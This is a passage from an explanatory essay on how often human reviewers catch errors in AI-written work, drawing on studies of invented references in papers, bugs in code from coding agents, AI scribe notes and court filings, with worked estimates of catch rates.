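Peer reviewers may notice more errors than they report, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list more. But this can't fully explain why errors are missing from their reports, because in Schroter's study the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with less than 40% of the others.

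Catch rates in these studies range from about 65% for errors that show on the page to about 30% for flaws in the design of a trial. Reviewers probably do catch visible errors more often, but the size of the difference is less certain, because the studies covered different professions, documents and time limits, and none gave the same professionals a mixture of gross and subtle errors in real AI output.

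### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Planting errors takes effort, and few organisations want to put false statements into documents they are about to publish. Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

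For a document, two reviewers work separately and then compare their lists. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If two reviewers each find 20 errors, and 10 of those are the same, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 30, so about 10 remain.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error that the first one found as an error that the first one missed. Gross and subtle errors break that assumption. Suppose a document has 20 gross errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, the results are:

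| | Present | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross errors | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 17 | 13 |

The estimated total is 22 × 22 ÷ 17, or about 28. Together the reviewers have found 27 errors, so they would conclude that one or two are left. In fact 13 are left, nearly all of them subtle.

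The estimate is too low because most of the first reviewer's 22 errors are gross. The second reviewer finds 17 of those 22, or 77%, and so appears to catch about three quarters of everything. The real figure is 55%. In general, if both reviewers have the same chance p of catching a given error, but p varies from one error to another, the estimate comes out at roughly:

true total × (average of p)² ÷ (average of p²)

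In the example, this is 40 × 0.55² ÷ 0.425, which again gives 28. The fraction equals 1 only when every error is equally easy to catch, and is smaller otherwise. Two reviewers who agree closely may therefore have found nearly every error, or only the easy ones.

Making a separate estimate for each kind of error works on average figures, since 18 × 18 ÷ 16.2 and 4 × 4 ÷ 0.8 both equal 20, but it can fail in an actual review. If the reviewers work independently, there is a 44% chance that they will find no subtle error in common, and the formula then divides by zero. A useful estimate for subtle errors would need a much longer document or several more reviewers.

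The method can also overestimate the number of errors when the reviewers have different strengths. Suppose a document has 20 wrong figures and 20 wrong citations. One reviewer catches 80% of the figures and 10% of the citations, and the other catches 10% of the figures and 80% of the citations. Each finds 18 errors, but only about three are found by both, so the estimate is 101 when the true number is 40. An overestimate at least leads to more checking. With two similar reviewers, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

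## Why do gross errors also get through review?

The capture-recapture example assumed that each reviewer catches 90% of the gross errors in a document. That is plausible only if the reviewer examines nearly all of the document, and reviewers of research papers seldom examine the reference list.

Like the retracted papers in Gu's test, an invented reference becomes a gross error once someone looks it up. Suppose a reviewer who searches for the title recognises the invention 99% of the time, but searches for only one reference in twenty. Then:

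catch rate = 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 5%

Perfect recognition would raise a reviewer's chance of catching the invented reference only from 4.95% to 5%, while looking up twice as many references would double it. Even with four reviewers, each picking references at random, the chance that at least one catches it is only 1 − 0.9505⁴, or about 18%.

### References that nobody looks up

The 5% is made up, but reviewers' own accounts suggest it isn't far-fetched. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) surveyed researchers in several fields, including 30 who reviewed papers. Of these reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing a fake one. Even when they noticed a suspicious reference, 44% of the survey's respondents would check it privately or ignore it.

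In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to a real-world test of the formula. They followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before journal review, through to publication. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. Authors, reviewers and editors together removed about 15%, which at 99% recognition would mean that somebody looked up about 15% of the references. The reviewers' own share could be smaller, since authors also drop references for unrelated reasons, or larger, since the sample leaves out papers that a journal rejected, perhaps after a reviewer found the fake.

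Some of the invented references that get through review are obviously fake. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its reference checker on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and its staff confirmed the results by hand. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references in 53 papers, each of which had at least three reviewers. Anyone who read the references would see the fault in at least seven of them. Two name the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others", two use author names that combine John, Jane, Smith and Doe, and three have an identification number that ends in "XXXX". One still carries the note "URL or arXiv ID to be updated", presumably left by a chatbot for the author to fill in.

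Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, rates how hard each kind of invention in the same list is to detect. Unfilled placeholders are trivial to detect. The hardest are invented references with the identification number of a real paper, because a reviewer who follows the link lands on a genuine article and may stop there. Ansari classifies about a third of the 100 this way, so a 99% recognition rate is probably too optimistic. But at 80% the catch rate would still be 4%, so the main problem would still be that reviewers look up so few references.

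Other conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology, and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of the 275, 154 were at EMNLP, which was 3.7% of that conference's papers that year. One accepted paper cited a supposed preprint whose identification number ended in 12345.

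These counts don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers found in papers that the conferences rejected. Authors also revise accepted papers before publication, so they may have added some of the references after review. Late additions can't explain the results for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, where GPTZero checked papers that were still under review. Ansari reports that GPTZero found more than 50 invented references there, and that reviewers had given some of the papers 8 out of 10.

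Journals have published whole lists of untraceable references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS*, a leading American science journal, published in September 2025. The commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The editors eventually noticed and retracted the commentary in July 2026.

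An editor who checks references can catch a fake that the author missed. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, described such a case in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, checked every one, but the journal's editor still found a fake. Topaz later led an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). At the time of the audit, 98.4% of those papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

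### Vegetative electron microscopy

Vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy. Yet Retraction Watch (2025) found nearly two dozen articles on Google Scholar that mention the vegetative version, and reviewers and editors at several journals had approved them. In November 2022 a Russian chemist used a pseudonym on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research, to point out the phrase in a paper on wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer, then searched for the phrase and found more examples.

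The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may not have originated with AI. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, two papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English, apparently through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Magazinov suggested another origin, in which software read straight across the two columns of a 1959 article and an AI model later picked up the result. Either way, the phrase's presence in a published paper is better evidence that reviewers missed an error than that a chatbot wrote the text.

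Honest reviewers may never have seen some of these papers. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 after an investigation raised concerns that included a compromised review process. Something similar may explain one of the cases of invented references that 李 and 梅 describe. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted that paper, by an American high-school student, and the retraction notice mentioned evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review.

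That excuse doesn't apply to a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose in an Elsevier journal. After the complaints, the journal's editor-in-chief considered the phrase and was "content" with it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov ridiculed the idea that bacterial cellulose is a vegetative structure. ADM+S reports that Elsevier has issued a correction for one paper containing the term. The editor had been alerted to the phrase and still gave the nonsense a meaning, much as readers supply a missing "to".

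### Looking without seeing

A reviewer can also look straight at a gross anomaly and not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment, published by Drew and colleagues in 2013, in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each radiologist read five scans, which each had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of the average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

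Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, so they weren't rushing past it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. With only 24 participants, the true share of radiologists who would miss it could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected while attending to another task. Partial matching explains why people accept Moses in place of Noah, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists missed the gorilla, which was large and dark, unlike the small bright nodules they were searching for. A referee who is reading to find out whether a method is new may likewise look through the references without noticing "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers therefore examine less of a page than the time they spend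 on it suggests.

Expertise gives only limited protection. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that the radiologists in Drew's experiment did slightly better than the novices, none of whom saw the gorilla. But it also argues that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse.

The radiologists' task was to find nodules and the gorilla had no medical meaning, so missing it was arguably not a mistake, and the experiment is a poor measure of how often they miss disease. But according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, other radiology experiments have used medically important surprises, such as a large breast mass. The same review notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice the next. An editor who has just corrected the misattributed figure in the water report could miss the date 31 June for the same reason.

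### Automation bias and complacency

When people know that a machine produced the work, they may check it less. Complacency, the gradual decline in checking after a long run of correct output, makes a reviewer less likely to examine a passage. Automation bias can also make a reviewer less likely to recognize an error, because someone who notices a conflict may side with the machine. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay written with the help of chatbots, mentions pilots who followed false cockpit alerts that their instruments contradicted.

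Neither explains much of what happened at the conferences. Reviewers there usually could not know that a chatbot had written a reference, and they trusted the authors, as reviewers did long before AI.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested how people respond to a machine's confidence. Online participants judged whether factual statements were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, along with a link to a Google search. The researchers recorded how long participants took, whether they clicked the link and whether they said they had used an outside source.

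Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as complacency would predict. But they also gave its estimates too little weight. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the statements rated 95% likely to be true really were true. Someone who simply followed an estimate of x would therefore be right with probability:

accuracy from following the AI = max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI was confident, participants did worse than they would have by copying it. Suppose the AI rates 100 statements 95% likely to be true, and 95 of them are. A participant who copies the AI gets 95 right. One who spots three of the five false statements but wrongly rejects ten of the true ones gets 88 right.

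Participants appear to have read the AI's estimates about correctly but put too much faith in their own evidence. Errors in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of their wrong answers. The drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of what they found out for themselves, but that may not hold elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people reduced their effort so much that a less precise AI led to better decisions overall.

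So a person can trust the AI too little and still not check its work enough. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of AI would not help a participant who already rejects ten true statements to catch three false ones. It might help someone reviewing a long draft, who gets no probability for each sentence and, unlike these participants, doesn't learn the right answer after each judgement.

### When skipping a check makes sense

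Stein warns against complacency but grants that it is "not irrational", because verifying an answer can take longer than generating it. The argument is stronger with numbers. A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 about 0.27% of the references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles were invented. If checking a reference takes one minute and catches 99% of invented ones, a reviewer would need just over six hours, on average, to find one. An unpaid reviewer could reasonably spend that time checking methods instead.

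Even errors that a reviewer could recognize without a search take a long time to find by eye. The papers that Xu and colleagues studied have about 39 references each. At that rate, the NeurIPS papers that GPTZero scanned contain roughly 189,000 references, at least seven of which are visibly absurd. Reading all the references at two seconds each would take about 105 hours, or 15 hours for each of the seven.

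The weakness in this defence is that the referee saves time while somebody else bears the harm. A lawyer who files an invented case has much more to lose, and so has more reason to check. In research, 91.5% of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed put the main responsibility for references on the authors. That is sensible, because an author who has read a paper can confirm in seconds that it exists. But a referee can reasonably skip the list only if the author has already checked it, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in formatted references without checking them.

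Software can also reduce the number of references people have to check by hand. Sakai and colleagues used a program that compared titles with databases and flagged 4,104 of about 742,000 references as suspicious. Checking those by hand is feasible, but it is still selective, since nobody looked at the other 99.4%.

Agarwal and colleagues' results support selective checking too. The best policy in their experiment was to accept the AI's answer when the AI was confident and give people only the uncertain cases. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would still receive some cases but would add almost nothing to accuracy.

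That policy requires a calibrated probability for each case, which an ordinary draft does not provide. The water report describes a nonexistent survey as confidently as it describes a real trial, so an editor who checks only what looks doubtful will leave the survey in.

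## Which kind of error dominates in AI-written code?

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which an editor can't do with a report on lead filters. Other programs also check code and reject much of the faulty code before a person reads it. Reviewers therefore see a different mix of errors from the one the AI system produced.

### What exposes an error

The simplest way to sort code errors is by what exposes them. Suppose the water department asks an AI system for software to handle its lead measurements.

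| Kind of error | What exposes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | The compiler or interpreter, which turns code into something a computer can execute | A bracket is never closed |
| It misbehaves in ordinary use | Almost any test | A request for the latest readings returns the oldest |
| It misbehaves on rare inputs | A test of that input, or a reader who thinks of it | The program crashes when a sensor sends nothing |
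| It has a security hole | A security check, or an attacker | A visitor can type database commands into the search box |
| It breaks a rule that only the business knows | Someone who knows the rule | The average includes readings from days with pipe repairs, which the department always leaves out |

An error is gross to anyone who tries the code if it stops the code from running or makes it work incorrectly in ordinary use. Security holes, broken business rules and bugs that appear only on rare inputs are usually subtle, because the program works correctly in an ordinary trial.

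This short Python function, an invented example, goes wrong on one input:

```python
def latest(readings, n):
    """Return the last n readings, oldest first."""
    return readings[-n:]
```

In Python, a negative position counts from the end of a list, and a colon with nothing after it means "up to the end". If the readings are 4, 7 and 9, asking for the last two gives 7 and 9. Asking for the last ten gives all three, which is sensible.

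The bug appears when the input is 0. Minus zero is zero, and position zero is the start of the list, so the function returns all three readings instead of none. If a web page used this function to show residents their unread lead warnings, someone with no unread warnings would see every warning they had received.

The function looks correct because it uses the normal Python idiom for the end of a list, and "-n" seems to match "last n" in the description. This is another case of partial matching, and a reader who knows the idiom well has little reason to check what happens when n is zero. The program also doesn't crash or print an error message that might prompt someone to look.

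Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reproduce a function written by GPT-3.5 that should report whether the labels in a collection are all lower-case text or all upper-case text. It crashes if it tries to check the case of a number, but sometimes it returns an answer before reaching the number. The labels "name" and 7 make it crash, while "Name" and 7 give the right answer because the function stops at the mixed-case word. Even a test that includes a number can therefore miss the bug.

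### What the studies count

Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, appeared in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, which include crashes, slowness and hard-to-maintain code, appeared in 59%. Syntax bugs, which stop code from running, appeared in 48%.

These percentages are shares of studies, not bugs. A study that found one syntax bug and a thousand functional bugs adds one to each total, so the percentages don't show how common each kind of bug is. The review also excludes studies mainly about security. Most of the evidence is about older models, since 85% of the studies tested the GPT family, often GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and fewer than 10% tested Claude or Gemini.

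The review describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax bugs among the easiest to diagnose and fix. The bugs they found hard included misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, such as a request for the last zero readings.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) made the largest comparison with human code in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. They collected human-written Python and Java functions from more than 17,000 projects and had ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder write functions from the same descriptions, for a total of over 500,000 samples. They then checked the samples with static analysis, in which a program searches code for known bad patterns without running it. On average, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human programmers in Python, but 22,000 more in Java. The models also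 produced more samples with security vulnerabilities in both languages.

The comparison can't show whether the functions did what they were supposed to do, because nobody ran the code. An analysis tool would find nothing wrong with the function for the latest readings. Even the category that Cotroneo and colleagues call "algorithm" includes rules against deeply nested code, which is hard to follow but may work correctly.

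In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysis to compare the code before and after each of 304,362 commits, or saved changes, in real GitHub projects. Each commit carried the mark of an AI coding tool (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin). Of the 484,606 issues that the commits introduced, 89.1% were code smells, 5.8% were runtime bugs and 5.1% were security issues.

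A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as an unused variable, that makes code harder to maintain. Taken literally, the finding that smells dominate means that the main flaw in AI-written code breaks nothing for now. Some smells aren't mistakes. Gao and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT function that finds the most frequently repeated stretch of text between a minimum and a maximum length, but never uses the maximum. The answer is still right, because any repeated stretch longer than the maximum contains a shorter one that repeats at least as often.

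The runtime bugs look surprisingly gross, since about 82% of them were references to something the code never defined. But that share reflects the tool as much as the code. Static analysis can detect an undefined name, but it can't detect that an average should leave out days with pipe repairs. The runtime bugs also came from only 1,646 commits, or about 17 per commit, so a few very bad commits may account for many of them.

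None of these studies reliably measures the split between gross and subtle errors. What happens to code before people review it is a better reason to expect that most errors in the code they review are subtle.

### What compilers and tests remove

A coding agent is an AI system that can edit files and run programs as well as write text. It typically writes a change, compiles the code, runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again if something fails. When the tests pass, it submits a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change. The project usually runs its own build and tests, a step called continuous integration. A person may then review the change before someone merges it into the main code.

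Suppose an agent's first drafts contain 100 errors, and that compilers and tests remove the following shares. The figures are made up.

| Kind of error | In the first drafts | Removed by compilers and tests | Left for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Misbehaves in ordinary use | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| Misbehaves on rare inputs | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Security hole or broken business rule | 10 | 10% | 9 |
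| Total | 100 | 72% | 28 |

Subtle errors make up 30% of the errors in the drafts but 25 of the 28 that reach the reviewer, or 89%. More generally, if s is the share of errors that are subtle at first, and the checks let through a fraction a of the gross errors and b of the subtle ones, then:

share that are subtle after the checks = s × b ÷ (s × b + (1 − s) × a)

This is larger than s whenever b is larger than a. A reviewer can therefore see mostly subtle mistakes even if the agent is not especially prone to making them.

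Studies of agents' real pull requests show part of this filter. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests were larger and failed more automated checks than merged ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work in which failing builds and tests were among the main reasons for rejection, along with duplicates and reviewers abandoning the pull request. These records don't include failures that an agent fixed before submitting the pull request.

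Tests only cover cases that someone thought of. An agent that forgets about zero when it writes a function will probably forget about it again when it writes the tests, and an agent that misunderstands the task can write tests that pass only if the code gives the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues describe bugs where the tests pass although the code is wrong, and report that the main cause is faulty assertions, which are the lines in a test that state what the result should be. Reviewers may miss faulty assertions too, since programmers in the experiment on AI-written postconditions often approved incorrect ones.

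Gross errors can also get past the filter if nothing runs the faulty line. Python normally doesn't raise an error for an undefined name until it runs the code that uses it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Devin added a line to Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, that passed on a value called "cache" without defining it. Like an invented reference, the bug was obvious once someone tried to use it, because anyone who used that function would have got an error. It still stayed for 42 days before the maintainer removed it, presumably because no test had run the line.

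### What survives after the merge

Some AI-written changes reach the main code without any review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Most of the rest had only AI reviewers, so people took part in recorded reviews of about 16% of the pull requests. People may have reviewed more than that, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones.

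Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human-written pull requests' share of about 14% by early 2026. However, in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

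*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what gets past review. The researchers followed 4,505 merged pull requests for 30 days each and looked for later changes that repaired them. The pull requests came from the versions of OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code in use between December 2024 and mid-2025. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human labels, decided whether each later change fixed the earlier one.

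Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' changes needed a fix. Over a period that covered both groups, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' changes probably need fixes more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

People only fix errors they notice, so this method favours errors that are noticed quickly. About half of the fixes in the 30-day period came within the first week. The bug in the function for the latest readings could remain for years if nobody asked for zero readings, and the change that introduced it would count as sound. The share of merged changes that contain an error is therefore probably well above 4.5%.

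Liu and colleagues followed issues for longer, checking whether each one was still in the latest version of the project. They found that 24.2% of all issues remained. The rate was 22.7% for code smells, 30.3% for runtime bugs and 41.1% for security issues. In a later revision of the study, which covered 302,600 commits, the overall rate was 22.7%.

The high figure for security issues is worrying, but some of them may have stayed in the code because they were harmless. One of the most common security warnings was for merely importing Python's standard module for starting other programs. The import can be risky, depending on how the code uses the module, but a maintainer often has no reason to remove it.

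### Why these figures are not catch rates

We can't conclude from the 24.2% that people caught the other 75.8%, because an issue also disappears from the count if someone deletes the file or rewrites it for another reason. The count doesn't separate issues that reviewers removed from those that later work removed.

Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 issues in each of two projects. In the first, reviewers remove 60 before the merge, and later work removes 30 of the remaining 40. In the second, reviewers remove none, and later work removes 75. The survival rate counted from the merge is 25% in both projects, but reviewers catch 60% of the issues in the first and none in the second.

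The share of changes merged without revision is no better a measure. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests from 2025 by hand. In 79.1% of them, they found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a revision. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) used a stricter measure and found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests consisted of a single, unrevised commit.

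A merged change may have no revisions because it was correct, because the reviewer missed an error, or because nobody read it. If 79 of 100 merged changes had no revisions, all 79 might be correct, or 30 of them might contain bugs that reviewers missed, so the figure doesn't show how many errors got past review.

Results also depend heavily on the project. Peralta and colleagues found that 165 of 167 merged Codex pull requests had no revisions, compared with only 11 of 49 from Copilot, and they attribute such differences partly to the projects' own review practices. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a similar pattern for changes meant to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

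Rejections are also a poor guide to which kind of error dominates. Only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected showed a clear failure by the agent. Others were duplicates or had gone stale, and a third had no visible reason for rejection. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that, when agent pull requests drew no comments, the accepted and rejected ones had very similar effects on complexity, code quality and vulnerabilities.

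### Is AI-written code harder to review?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its tests can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Spinellis also argues that people make errors in many different ways, so a reviewer who thinks differently from the author may notice what went wrong, whereas AI-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

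The point about understanding seems right, because usually at least one person has understood human-written code, while nobody may have understood code written by an agent. The point about plausibility is weaker. Human code also goes through compilers and tests, and the bugs that remain tend to look right too. Many human programmers have forgotten to handle zero, for example. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that most kinds of bug in AI-written code also occur in human code, although invented functions and libraries are more characteristic of AI.

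Direct comparisons of how AI-written and human-written code are reviewed have mixed results. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found no statistically significant difference in how often people revised Claude Code's pull requests and human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds might mean that the code was harder to judge or that reviewers found more wrong with it.

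Evidence on duplicated code partly supports Spinellis. An agent may write a new function for something the project can already do, and a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, scored each change in one project by how closely any of its new functions resembled an existing one. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Yet across a wider set of projects, reviewers' comments on agents' code were slightly more neutral or positive in tone than their comments on human code. Huang and colleagues suggest that reviewers miss the duplication because the code looks plausible. They may be right, but tone is weak evidence of what reviewers noticed, since people can point out a serious fault politely.

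The higher rate of later fixes for agents' code doesn't settle the matter either. The number of errors that survive review is:

surviving errors = errors submitted × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors in human code. Agents' code would have 1.6 times as many surviving errors if agents submitted 1.6 times as many and reviewers still caught half, or if agents submitted the same number and reviewers caught only 20%. Researchers would need to plant the same bugs in both kinds of code to tell these two cases apart.

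Even if reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors in agents' code, they may have done so because they examined less of it, not because the errors were harder to recognise. The comparison with human code covers changes merged before July 2025, and Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found no human review for over half of the agent pull requests merged around that time.

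## Which kind of error dominates in AI-written documents?

Documents such as clinical notes and legal briefs can't be compiled or run like code before a person reads them, so an AI system's gross errors can reach the reviewer along with its subtle ones.

The possible faults are also more varied. Besides the kinds in the water report, a document can repeat outdated facts or state a possibility as a certainty. Apart from invented content, most of these faults are subtle.

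### Clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then signs. Audits of these notes have mostly found omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Biro and colleagues tested two commercial products, and omissions made up 54% of errors for one and 83% for the other. The 86.3% figure is for ChatGPT-4, which is now several generations old.

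The same researchers then made their own count in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models were then told to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure.

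The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that notes need checking. But they did not test any of their own products, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings.

Some errors were gross. One scribe gave a patient's name as Gemzar, which is a chemotherapy drug, and recorded another patient's temperature as 13.7°C. Many other errors would look normal to anyone who had not been at the consultation. Notes described an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it, and listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. After some telephone consultations, two of the scribes reported physical examination findings, an error that the clinician on the call would spot at once but the next doctor to open the record would miss.

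Omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified findings, a much smaller share than in the human audits. Wrong details made up 33.5% and additions 29.3%. The standard of proof explains part of the difference from the human audits. The AI reviewers upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because a wrong dose is clearly an error, while a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact was unimportant. However, when one of the models reviewed a fifth of the notes again under a much more lenient instruction, omissions still made up only 28.2% of the errors it upheld. The choice of searches may explain some of the remaining difference, because only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for missing information and the rest looked for errors in what was written.

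The results agree better when researchers count notes with errors instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which 50 doctors annotated AI-written notes. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. Transcripts normally have more sentences than notes, so omissions probably outnumbered hallucinations by more than two to one.

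Omissions are therefore probably the most common single kind of error in clinical notes, though additions and wrong details together may be as numerous. Even the audits could miss some omissions, because they compare a note with what people said in the consultation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from a related task, drafting replies to patients' messages. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous, and the AI system drafted a reply about adjusting her diet. Her physician replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A checker could not have told from her message that this question was missing.

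### 6.2% or 24.4%?

The share of AI-written notes found to contain errors depends heavily on who reviews them. In the comparison mentioned earlier, which covered 385 consultations in five countries, unaided clinicians flagged 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer flagged 24.4%. A company that makes an AI scribe ran the comparison.

Either figure could be wrong, since a reviewer can miss faulty notes and can also flag sound ones:

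share of notes flagged = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Assuming the clinicians raised no false alarms, the true share of faulty notes is closer to 24.4% than to 6.2% if they caught fewer than about 40% of those notes (6.2 ÷ 15.3, where 15.3% is the midpoint). At the catch rates in Biro and colleagues' planted-error study, between a quarter and a third, the true share would be between 19% and 25%. These estimates are probably a little high, because a note with several errors gives a clinician several chances to notice one.

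The 6.2% figure can be right only if the automated reviewer flagged at least 19% of the sound notes. This is possible, since another company's researchers cut the share of notes they flagged from 35.2% to 9.1% just by accepting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. If a patient describes a sore throat and a fever and the note says "probable infection", for example, reviewers would disagree about whether that is an unsupported claim or ordinary medicine.

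Even after clinicians check the flagged errors, some doubt remains about whether the errors are real. In the census, two clinicians judged 46 flagged errors without knowing which ones the AI panel had upheld. They called 45 genuine, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. They may have been right, or they may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them. In another study, ten clinicians who judged flagged errors agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance.

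If an error means anything that a clinician would correct once someone pointed it out, 24.4% is probably nearer the true rate. The 6.2% is better evidence of how much clinicians notice unaided. The census shows how much the rate depends on the definition of an error. When told to refute any suspected errors it could, one model found errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes, and a different company's model found them in 54.8%. When told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the first model found errors in 96.5%.

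Such figures would be easier to interpret alongside error rates for human work. One scribe maker's study reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes, but the same test also found them in 20% of the physicians' own notes.

### Court filings

The best-known record of AI errors in legal documents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions compiled by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system made up, as well as a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

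Each entry lists the kinds of fault involved, and a single decision can involve more than one. The table compares five of the earliest entries with the 50 that Charlotin listed for two weeks in November 2025.

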